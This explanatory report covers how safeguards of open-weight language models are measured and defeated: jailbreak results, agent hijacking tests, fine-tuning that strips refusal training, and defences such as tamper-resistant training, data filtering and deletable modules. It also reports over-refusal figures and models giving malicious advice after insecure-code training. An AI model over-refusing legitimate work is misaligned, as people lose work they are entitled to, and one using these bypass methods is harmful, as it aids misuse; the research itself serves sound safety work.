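The filter may do worse on questions from elsewhere, because DeepSeek wrote the test questions, the filter's rules and the grading instructions. The company reports that GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with human judgement more than 95% of the time in a sample. These figures also exclude the effect of bans and account checks, because the test used single exchanges, and they don't cover copies with altered weights.

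The paper also reports that R1 averages 95.0 on six public safety benchmarks with the filter and 85.9 without it. The whole drop comes from HarmBench, where the score falls from 89.3 to 35.0, because the paper gives only one figure for each of the other five benchmarks and uses it in both averages. DeepSeek traces R1's weakness on HarmBench to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, so the 9-point gap reveals little about help with weapons or fraud. Hiding R1's written reasoning raises the unfiltered HarmBench score from 35.0 to 58.0. A hosted service can hide that reasoning from users, but someone running the weights can read all of it.

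Guo and colleagues conclude that R1's built-in safety is "moderate" and comparable to GPT-4o's. This is about right for direct questions, where GPT-4o gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time. But jailbreaks raised GPT-4o's rate to 30.4% and R1's to 85.9%, so the two were no longer comparable. The comparison is also uneven because DeepSeek's figures for other companies' models include any external controls those companies run.

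DeepSeek says that open models are more vulnerable to jailbreaks because local copies lack a risk control system. Its own results only partly support this, because Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which is also open-weight, gave unsafe answers to 29.7% of the jailbreak questions, slightly fewer than GPT-4o. Unless Alibaba's model was helped by a filter, R1's own training explains much of R1's result.

Outside researchers found similar weaknesses. In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 gave ten times as many unsafe responses as OpenAI's o3-mini, and many of them were excessively detailed. OpenAI offered o3-mini only as a hosted service, so this test also compared a model with a product. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3, which was built on the same base model. In DeepSeek's own tests without the filter, V3 also did better than R1, giving unsafe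 answers to 17.6% of the direct questions and 36.4% of the jailbreaks. Comparing R1 with V3 is more informative about R1's training, because both models come from the same company and neither had the filter.

### Government tests of models as shipped

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, has tested several Chinese open-weight models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June and that was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers without adding filters, but it tested the American models with the external safeguards that the public gets. The comparison therefore shows what someone trying to misuse each product would face, but not which developer's refusal training is better.

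CAISI ran two cyber tests on GLM-5.2. In the first, it sent 30 requests for help with attacks, each with an openly malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. In the second, CAISI gave the model ten longer tasks that involved building working exploits for known software flaws, without an openly malicious purpose. The model never refused, although each task could run to 300 messages. Its refusal training apparently taught it to react much more to stated bad intent, which an attacker can leave out, than to the work itself.

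On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied less often than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, a calendar entry or a document that the model reads while working for someone else. None of 31 public attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. The model also resisted automated attacks for longer than other open-weight models, though not for as long as the American models. This built-in safeguard may be more durable in practice than refusal training because it protects the people who run the model, so they have no reason to remove it.

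The non-profit SaferAI got a starker result from the same model. According to The Next Web, which relied on TechCrunch's reporting, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, which has both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark with it. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and did not answer TechCrunch's questions.

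SaferAI reportedly tested GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own interface, not on a private copy. If so, any filters Z.ai was running didn't stop these tasks either, and someone who switched from the hosted service to the downloaded weights would have lost no protection on them. Like SaferAI, CAISI found no refusals in its exploit-building test. CAISI did record refusals in its first test, but those requests were openly malicious, so they don't contradict SaferAI's result.

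CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then jointly tested Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3's safeguards did not block exploit development or offensive cyber operations. In a simulated company network with deliberate weaknesses, K3 completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts after the evaluators gave it initial access. TechInformed reports that Moonshot AI published the weights after this assessment, so the evaluators probably did not test the public download.

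CAISI doesn't run the same tests on every model. Its November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot AI model, reported on capabilities and political censorship but not on refusals of harmful requests. The censorship results show how much trained behaviour can vary with language. The model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English, so testing refusals in one language may not reliably show how the model responds in another.

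Developers' choices seem to explain more of the variation in models' safeguards than nationality does. An article in Just Security concludes from CAISI's work that safeguards in Chinese models are consistently weak, citing a DeepSeek model that complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams. R1's results without its filter also support that claim. However, CAISI's own verdict on GLM-5.2 is "mixed", and Qwen2.5 did about as well as GPT-4o in DeepSeek's jailbreak test.

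### What refusal rates can and can't show

A refusal rate measures how often one model, in one configuration, refused one set of prompts. It helps compare versions of a model under the same conditions, as DeepSeek did, and find gaps such as the one in GLM-5.2's response to exploit work. It can't show how much harm an answer would do. CAISI's biology test, for example, measures whether a model complied and in how much detail, but not whether the answer was correct. Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so a model can comply more often and still give less help.

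A high refusal rate isn't a good result in itself. In DeepSeek's test of direct questions, OpenAI's o1 refused 50.4% and gave unsafe answers to 9.0%, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 3.6% and gave unsafe answers to 10.7%. The two were almost equally safe by this measure, but o1 refused about fourteen times as many questions, including many it could have answered safely.

Scoring rules can give a high safety score to a model that isn't useful. In a test in 50 languages, DeepSeek gave five points for a safe answer, four for a refusal and none for an unsafe answer. A program that refused every request would be useless but would score 80%. The downloadable R1, which comes without the filter, scored 74.2%, and R1 with the filter scored 85.9%.

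False refusals also stop legitimate work, as Hugging Face found when closed models blocked its investigation of a cyberattack. When the model is open-weight, they give honest users a reason to look for a modified copy that never refuses.

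## How built-in safeguards hold up when users modify the model

Tamper resistance is the effort it takes to modify a model until a built-in safeguard, such as refusal training, fails. Tampering is any change to a downloaded model that weakens its safeguards or adds harmful abilities, whether or not anyone intended it.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) defines tamper resistance in a way researchers can test. An attacker with limited compute modifies the weights of a model released with a safeguard. The safeguard counts as tamper-resistant if the model still scores well on a safety test after a wide range of strong attacks. The model must also stay useful, because otherwise a developer could defeat every attack by replacing the weights with random numbers. The attacker must have far less compute than pretraining requires, since anyone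 with that much could train a model without safeguards.

Under this definition, a safeguard can be tamper-resistant without being permanent. Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make tampering too difficult to be worth the effort.

### Steps, examples and money

Researchers measure the effort needed to remove a safeguard in different units (training steps, examples, tokens, computing time or money), so their results are hard to compare. A training step is one adjustment of the model's weights, made after each batch of examples. With 32 examples in a batch, 300 steps use 9,600 examples. At that batch size, one paper may report that a safeguard survived almost 10,000 examples and another that it failed after 300 steps, although both describe about the same amount of training.

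Researchers who propose a new defence often report that it withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other teams attack such defences, the best withstand only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Part of the difference may come from counting examples in one case and steps in the other. The outside tests are still the better guide, because the inventors of a defence have less reason to look hard for an attack that breaks it.

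Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An attacker also needs suitable training data. Data about weapons may be harder to get than computing time, but the researchers say it's unclear how much of an obstacle this is.

### Knowledge a model withholds and knowledge it lacks

Two chat models that both fail to explain how to make a virus more dangerous can respond very differently to tampering. Suppose one was pretrained on text about the subject and then trained to refuse such questions, while the other was never trained on that text. Tests of the released models might not distinguish them, but an attacker would only have to remove the first model's tendency to refuse, whereas they would have to train the second on the biology.

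In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) quote Jain and colleagues, who describe fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model already has. Refusal training is one such wrapper, and users can easily undo it because further fine-tuning can restore a hidden ability with very little data. In the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) judge the technical protections for open-weight models to be immature overall.

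Developers have tried using further training to remove a finished model's knowledge of a chosen subject, rather than just teaching the model to withhold it. This is called unlearning. It often seems to work at first, because the model starts to fail questions on the subject. But Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning. A model can't learn a field of science from so few examples, so it must already have had most of the knowledge.

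People can also weaken a safeguard by accident. A company might fine-tune a chat model on its own harmless documents and find that the new version refuses less often. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues point out in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) that the company may then publish the model or offer it as a service, where people with worse intentions can use it. They think developers should plan for this as for any foreseeable accident. An honest company therefore has good reason to repeat the original developer's refusal tests after fine-tuning a model.

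Fine-tuning a model on narrow but harmful material can affect its behavior more widely. Bengio and colleagues describe models that learned to write insecure code and then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

### FAR.AI's measure of the safety gap

If most safeguards only hide knowledge, tests of a released model will miss much of what it can do. Dombrowski and colleagues at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI use the term "safety gap" for the difference in dangerous ability between a model as released and the same model without its safeguards.

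They estimate dangerous ability by multiplying two rates:

$$\text{dangerous ability} = \text{compliance} \times \text{accuracy}$$

Compliance is the share of dangerous requests that the model answers. For biology, Dombrowski and colleagues measured it with 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons, using an automatic grader to judge whether each answer complied. Accuracy is the share of correct answers on the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). Its four-option multiple-choice questions are harmless in themselves but test expert knowledge close to the dangerous kind. The researchers counted the option the model rated most likely as its answer, so they could measure knowledge even in a model that would otherwise refuse.

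They multiply the two rates because an answer helps an attacker only if the model complies and the answer is correct. A model that always complies but never answers correctly therefore scores zero, as does an expert model that always refuses.

They applied the measure to five Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy rose with size, from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Most of the released models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while models without safeguards complied with up to 95%. The example below uses the two accuracy figures and assumes, for simplicity, that both models comply with 4% of dangerous requests before the safeguards are removed and 95% after.

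| | 1 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Dangerous ability as released | 0.04 × 0.55 ≈ 0.02 | 0.04 × 0.85 ≈ 0.03 |
| Dangerous ability without safeguards | 0.95 × 0.55 ≈ 0.52 | 0.95 × 0.85 ≈ 0.81 |
| Safety gap | about 0.50 | about 0.77 |

As released, the two models look almost equally safe. The gap grows because the larger model has more knowledge, which its low compliance rate hides. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in their measurements and in a second family, Qwen 2.5, with models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

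The example probably understates how fast the gap grows. Random guessing scores 25% on a test with four options per question. If a model can answer a share $k$ of the questions without guessing and guesses the rest, its accuracy is $k + (1-k)/4$. An accuracy of 55% then means $k$ is 40%, and an accuracy of 85% means $k$ is 80%. With these values, the gap doubles from about 0.36 to 0.73, whereas in the table it grows by roughly half.

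A small gap doesn't necessarily mean that a model is safe. Llama 3.3 70B complied with dangerous requests much more often than the other released models, which by itself makes its gap smaller. A model without any refusal training would have almost no gap and could still be the most dangerous. The gap measures how much the safeguards were holding back, so readers also need the score without safeguards.

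The measure has other weaknesses, several of which Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. A model may do worse on real weapons questions than on harmless ones about related science, in which case the product overstates the danger. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is a poor guide to the quality of a long answer. Some of the modified models scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower on harmless trivia, with smaller losses in the larger models. The five Llama models come from three successive versions, so they differ in more than size. The overall trend is still easy to believe, since larger models generally contain more knowledge.

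### Training against simulated attacks

None of the Llama 3 models had safeguards designed to survive tampering. Tamirisa and colleagues tried to build such safeguards with a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR).

TAR begins with an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or unlearning. The developer then repeatedly simulates attacks on the model, checks how safe the attacked copy is, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack will do less damage. The objective is:

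$$\min_{\theta}\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

$\theta$ is the published weights, and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the weights after a simulated attack. The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked copy remains safe, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the kinds of attack used in training. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is low when the published model still predicts ordinary text well and processes it much as before. The two numbers $\lambda$ set how much each goal counts.

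The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. Earlier work had trained models to make the attacker's prediction errors as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the errors rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack, but the attack then recovered and succeeded. For dangerous knowledge, training the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about the next token worked better. Over the course of TAR training, this came to obstruct the simulated attacks from start to finish.

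TAR's developers tested the finished safeguards against up to 26 attacks, many of which were not used in training, and compared the method with 12 other safeguards. They report that TAR withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, held up far better than the alternatives, and preserved the model's ordinary abilities. They also kept adding attacks that had broken earlier versions, which is good practice. But their main comparison averages results across all the attacks, although a real attacker needs only one that works.

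O'Brien and colleagues report that other teams (Qi and colleagues, 2024; Che and colleagues, 2025) later tested TAR and found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly. Models trained with TAR also wrote less fluently and lost abilities that the safeguard was not meant to remove. Dombrowski and colleagues cite Qi's work as showing that small differences in an attacker's training settings can defeat such safeguards.

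TAR's developers claimed it could resist hundreds of fine-tuning steps, and the best result for any such defence in outside tests is also several hundred. The disagreement therefore seems to be more about how many kinds of attack a safeguard can withstand than about how long an attack lasts. TAR is trained against simulated attacks, and an attacker can use a different kind. Casper and colleagues suggest training against a wider variety of attacks, or starting the defence during pretraining. They also acknowledge that post-training may never be able to remove some kinds of knowledge deeply enough.

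Some researchers have proposed teaching a model false information about dangerous procedures, so that an attacker who got past the refusals would receive useless instructions. O'Brien and colleagues tried this at scale by training on artificial documents and reported negative results.

### Leaving the subject out of pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues had more success by removing texts about dangerous biology from the data before training. They were mainly from the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using all the data for some models and a filtered version for others.

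The filter worked in two stages. Software first searched each document for technical terms that occur in papers on risky areas of biology. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A small language model then checked whether the rest concerned the unwanted subject or were ordinary biology. Using the more expensive model on only these documents saved money.

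The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more listed terms, which came to 8.4% of the pretraining documents. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, so they also removed many harmless texts.

The filtered models did much worse on WMDP's biology questions, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no decline in unrelated abilities. When they tried to teach the missing biology back, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text, over ten times as much as models with the best earlier safeguards added after pretraining withstood. They left TAR out of this comparison because it took a lot of compute and was delicate to use, so they didn't directly measure how filtering compares with it.

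Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 data-centre processors, less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The main drawback is that a developer has to filter before pretraining. Casper and colleagues note that mistakes may become apparent only after a long training run, which the developer might then have to repeat. A company that discovers a problem in a finished model can't use filtering to fix it without training again from the start.

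Filtering greatly increases the training needed to tamper with a model, but an attacker still needs far less than it takes to build one. The longest attack used 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the number used to train the model. An attacker who can collect enough text on the subject may eventually succeed.

The experiment provides limited evidence about chatbots. O'Brien and colleagues needed only answers to single questions, so they did not turn their models into chat models. The models were also weak by current standards. The unfiltered one scored about 50% on the public WMDP biology test, less than the smallest Llama 3 model in FAR.AI's study. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each document, would need much more thorough filtering.

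Filtering has had mixed results at larger scale. Casper and colleagues cite other work in which it reduced a model's knowledge of biological risks, but also a finding that the filtering applied to OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. They suspect that the details of the method matter. Their survey isn't fully independent of *Deep Ignorance*, since Casper and O'Brien led both.

### Where filtering falls short

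O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data filtered to remove dangerous biology could still answer questions about it when the prompt contained a text with the relevant information. An attacker could therefore supply a scientific paper or connect the model to a search engine.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker lacks. Someone who already has the right paper may need little help from a model, but a novice may be unable to apply it, and a model that can read and explain it could help. Finding the right paper is also hard. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do. The same may be true of models, in which case filtering would still hinder an attacker who relied on a model to find papers. They know of no test of this in large models.

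O'Brien and colleagues also combined filtering with circuit breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. This made the model less able to use dangerous information in a prompt, which was where filtering was weakest. But circuit breaking is applied to a finished model, and attackers can undo it. None of the defences they tested, alone or together, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the missing information.

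Filtering training data seems to work best when a dangerous ability depends on extensive specialised knowledge, as in biology. It does less to prevent offensive language, which a model can piece together from ordinary text. Filtering also cannot replace refusal training, because deleting documents does not teach a model to decline requests.

Filtering is harder to apply to hacking than to biology, because a programmer who secures a server needs to understand how others might break into it, and much of the same knowledge goes into writing ordinary software. Bengio and colleagues add that strong coding ability is commercially valuable, so developers are reluctant to remove anything that might weaken it. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without damaging defensive work. Filtering is the best-tested safeguard against tampering, but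 for now it covers only some of the dangers that worry governments.

### Modules that a developer can delete

Filtering also takes useful knowledge away from legitimate users. Anthropic gives the example of a developer who wants one version of a model that can discuss advanced virology with a vetted biosecurity laboratory and another that can't. With filtering, the developer must train two models, and training the second would be prohibitively expensive for the largest models.

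In July 2026, AE Studio and Anthropic published a method meant to produce versions of a model with and without dangerous knowledge from a single training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes the method, called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which keeps dangerous knowledge in small parts of the network that the developer can delete.

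In each layer of the network, GRAM extends a block of units with a small extra module for every sensitive subject:

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

The block takes in the numbers $h_{\text{in}}$ and outputs $h_{\text{out}}$. $E_{\text{core}}$ is the general part, which is always on, and $E_i$ is the module for subject $i$. The switch $m_i$ is 1 when that module is on and 0 when it is off.

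During training on virology text, the software always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the general part, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. During training on general text, it occasionally switches on a random module so that the general part learns to work well with or without it. After training, the developer can delete the virology module from every layer.

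Roland and colleagues measured each version's remaining knowledge by comparing it with an ordinary model trained on everything. A score of 0.6 on a topic means that the version predicts text on that topic as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. On a set of simple children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on topics it was meant to keep, against 0.96 for separately filtered models. On one topic it was meant to lose, GRAM scored 0.61, against 0.65 for filtering. Both of these last scores are well above zero because a model that has never read stories on a topic can still predict much of their grammar and common words.

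They next trained models with 800 million parameters on general text and four specialised subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. GRAM again performed about as well as five separately filtered models, with roughly a fifth of their combined training. Its four modules allow sixteen combinations of subjects. The cybersecurity data came from research papers, and the test measured how well the model predicted such papers, so it doesn't show that deleting the module would stop a model from hacking.

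GRAM had a clearer advantage when Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data. Filtering can remove only what somebody has identified, so unlabelled virology papers stay in the training data. The filtered models scored 0.85 and GRAM 0.60 on the subjects they were meant to lose. Roland and colleagues think, but have not yet confirmed, that once a module begins to specialise, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text. The result could matter in practice because no developer can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

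Roland and colleagues ran a much milder tampering test than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuning each model on about half a million tokens from the deleted subject, compared with 300 million in the earlier test. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, while the fine-tuning mostly reversed the unlearning method they included for comparison. They say the test represents an attacker with limited means, and they expect a better-equipped one to recover part of the knowledge even from a filtered model.

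Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model of the same size on the deleted subject. This is encouraging for developers, but they note that larger models were still better at the deleted subjects than smaller ones, and misuse depends on that absolute ability. They had the resources for only one run at each of the two largest sizes, and one of GRAM's results at 5 billion parameters was inconsistent with the rest.

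A company could delete the dangerous modules, publish the remaining model's weights and offer the full model as a hosted service to approved customers. In a July 2026 statement opposing a ban on open-weight models, Anthropic named modular training as one promising way to make such models safer. A developer that plans to publish only one version gains less from GRAM because it could filter the data instead, though the result with missing labels would still be a reason to use GRAM.

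Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models. Roland and colleagues don't know whether instruction tuning or RLHF, which come later in training, would strengthen or weaken the separation between modules, so the method is still some way from producing a chatbot.

No outside test of GRAM seems to have appeared yet. Ghosal and colleagues developed a similar method at the same time, but it targets individual facts, and they did not check GRAM's results. TAR also did well in its inventors' tests, before other teams attacked it with different settings.

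## Testing for the worst that users could make of a model

Measuring how often a chat model refuses harmful requests tests the version that honest users will run. Once the weights are public, a misuser can modify the model so that it never refuses and may know more. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls the failure to account for this the key flaw in how developers had estimated the harm from earlier open-weight releases. In OpenAI's tests for the paper, the released gpt-oss scored zero on long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer, while a version that OpenAI had modified scored above the human expert baseline.

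In worst-case testing, testers modify a model as a capable misuser might, then measure what it can do. FAR.AI's safety gap compares a model with and without its safeguards, whereas worst-case testers also try to add dangerous abilities. The UK AI Security Institute calls such testing "a crucial step" for open-weight releases. The fullest public example is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss. OpenAI delayed the model in July 2025 to run more safety tests and released it in August.

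### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model counts as High if it makes novices meaningfully more able to create a known biological threat. OpenAI also asked whether publishing the weights would make open models more capable in biology than they already were.

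The imagined attacker has skilled staff, good infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but can't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods on a near-final version of the larger gpt-oss model. They trained one version to stop refusing requests, one to be as capable as possible in biology and one to be as capable as possible in hacking. The first version refused almost no unsafe requests and kept the model's general abilities. OpenAI did not publish any of these versions.

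The framework also covers AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI did not train a version of gpt-oss to test this, because the model was far below the High threshold and further fine-tuning seemed unlikely to change that.

Wallace and colleagues mainly compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High. If the modified model could do no more than o3, it should be below High as well. This reasoning depends on the earlier judgement about o3. They also compared the modified model with other open models, namely Kimi K2, Qwen 3 Thinking and an updated DeepSeek-R1.

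### Strong on biology questions, weaker on laboratory errors

OpenAI used four main biology tests. The expert figures below come from people with doctorates in relevant fields, except the first figure, which is an approximate baseline.

| Test | Expert score | Modified gpt-oss against experts | Modified gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on creating biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below |
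| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | One point above |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below | Below |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Below | Below |

The one-point lead over o3 is too small to matter, and o3 comes first on that test too in OpenAI's model card, which reports on the final release version. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further automated tests, on which the modified model did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1. The modified model was less reliable than o3 and gave shallower answers across SecureBio's wider assessment, which included manual red-teaming.

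The modified gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open models, but mostly by a small margin. It roughly tied with Kimi K2 on hands-on knowledge and with all three rivals on the long answers. It was clearly better than all of them only on TroubleshootingBench, where the unmodified gpt-oss was also better. OpenAI did not modify the rivals or give them the same tools, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore underestimated the worst those models could do. This makes their conclusion safer, because a fairer comparison would probably have shrunk gpt-oss's lead.

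These tests measure the risk of real harm only indirectly. Most of the questions are harmless in themselves and concern steps where an attacker might get stuck, such as working out why an experiment failed. A good score doesn't show that a novice could carry out the work, and a text-only model can't look at a photograph of a failed culture. Even so, the tests can provide evidence of safety, because a model that can't find the mistake in a written procedure is unlikely to help a novice who has made one.

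The verdict on biology depends heavily on those two error-finding tests, since the modified model beat at least some expert baselines on the others. One outside recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI refused, saying that no other test gave the same signal and that removing it would leave a major gap. Both positions are reasonable, but if a model has to beat experts on every test to count as High, one hard test is enough to keep it from that rating. TroubleshootingBench makes this less worrying, because OpenAI built it from procedures that aren't available online and its result agreed with ProtocolQA's.

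### Little gain in hacking

OpenAI tested cybersecurity skills with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. On the professional-level challenges, the modified model scored three percentage points below o3. It did slightly better than the original gpt-oss, but the difference was within the margin of error.

OpenAI also ran five simulated networks in which a model had to chain several steps into a complete attack. No model completed any of them unaided. Wallace and colleagues imply that there were some successes when the models received hints, but OpenAI's model card reports none.

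Because gpt-oss had never refused these tests, there were no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, mishandling tools or giving up too early, and training on hacking problems did little to correct them.

An attacker can also simply try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated the effect of repeated attempts with this formula:

$$\text{share solved} = 1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

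$p$ is the chance of success on one attempt and $k$ is the number of attempts. The exponent $\alpha$ accounts for a model often failing the same way twice, and $\alpha = 1$ means that every attempt is independent. To illustrate, with a 20% chance per attempt, ten attempts succeed at least once 89% of the time if $\alpha = 1$, but only 51% of the time if $\alpha = 0.5$. From the real scores, Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone privately searching published code for flaws, but they would probably attract attention against a live system.

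The simulated networks were simpler than real company networks, so success there would not have proved that a model could attack a real one. Failure was more informative, because it meant the model lacked skills it would need for a real attack. But such results can go out of date quickly. A year later, Kimi K3 completed its 32-step attack in the joint British and American tests.

### Outside reviewers and an unpublished threshold

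OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the modified gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues write that their findings contributed to the decision to release the model. OpenAI built the model, attacked it, set the standard and decided whether the model had passed. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that the company relied on its own framework and decided without external oversight.

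OpenAI did, however, ask SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review its methods. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered urgent. Some of the resulting changes affected the evidence itself. For example, OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated the models' performance and reran every model on it.

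The review was narrow, according to METR (2025). OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its public account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between a draft of the study and the published version, but it says its conclusions did not change.

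METR judges that OpenAI carried out five of its six urgent recommendations. The sixth asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, including which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI first replied that it decides through a "holistic process". When METR followed up, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

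The objection that OpenAI judged its own case is thus partly right. A developer that wants to publish its model has a motive to attack it half-heartedly, but outsiders could examine how OpenAI carried out the attack. They saw non-public details of the training data and questioned the researchers, which makes the test scores fairly believable. They could not check whether those scores were low enough. Few organisations can match OpenAI's training methods, so an outside evaluator working alone would probably have mounted a weaker attack, which would have made the model look safer.

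### How long a result holds

OpenAI tested gpt-oss with the methods of mid-2025, but people can keep the weights for as long as they like. OpenAI says the model's cybersecurity scores are probably lower bounds, since better tools around the model could raise them substantially. Wallace and colleagues add that their specialist training data were small and incomplete. Casper and colleagues cite work on other models, where simple changes brought out much more ability than the standard tests had shown.

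In reply, Wallace and colleagues can point to several attempts to get more out of the model. Having it answer biology questions repeatedly and using its most common answer did not help, and none of the other methods they tried in cybersecurity added more than four percentage points. This is good evidence that the results did not depend on one poorly chosen method, although it can't rule out methods that nobody had invented yet. The study also left out some present-day cases, such as METR's example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own research and publishes the result, with no harmful intent. Such a company could have more resources than the attacker OpenAI imagined.

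A future attacker with better methods might not choose gpt-oss, because stronger open models will be available. That makes gpt-oss less of a concern, but it also means each new release has to be tested with the methods available at the time.

The comparison with other open models is even less stable, because a release looks less risky once other companies have published comparable models. When OpenAI began its tests, DeepSeek-R1 was the main rival, and SecureBio found that the modified gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out before the work was finished. OpenAI tested them itself and concluded that they were competitive with the modified gpt-oss, so releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance the field.

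Small increases in risk can add up over successive releases. Suppose experts score 54% on a test and the best open model scores 40%. If each new release is 3 points better than the last, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, yet the fifth release passes the experts. Wallace and colleagues warn about this progression and say that developers should consider absolute risk as well as the risk a release adds. OpenAI did apply an absolute limit by requiring gpt-oss to stay below High. But the company hasn't published that limit in usable detail, so outsiders can't tell how close a model is to it. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace.

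### Which developers publish such tests

In a survey that appeared in March 2026, Casper and colleagues said gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported testing it in this way before release. Among organisations that had released a general-purpose model in 2025, they took the ten with the most downloads on Hugging Face and read the documentation for each one's most popular model. Six of the ten documents mentioned selecting training data for safety, but only OpenAI's document reported tests of a modified model. The other nine developers included Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

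Casper and colleagues stress that a developer may have run tests without mentioning them. They also note that the field has no standard procedure for such tests, so developers have no accepted set to run. Petropoulos and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss and presented no comparable evaluations.

The survey counted downloads up to October 2025, so it can't show whether developers tested later releases such as Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4, Mistral Large 4 or OpenAI's newer open models. Moonshot AI's launch post for K3 described no such tests, but the company left details to its technical report.

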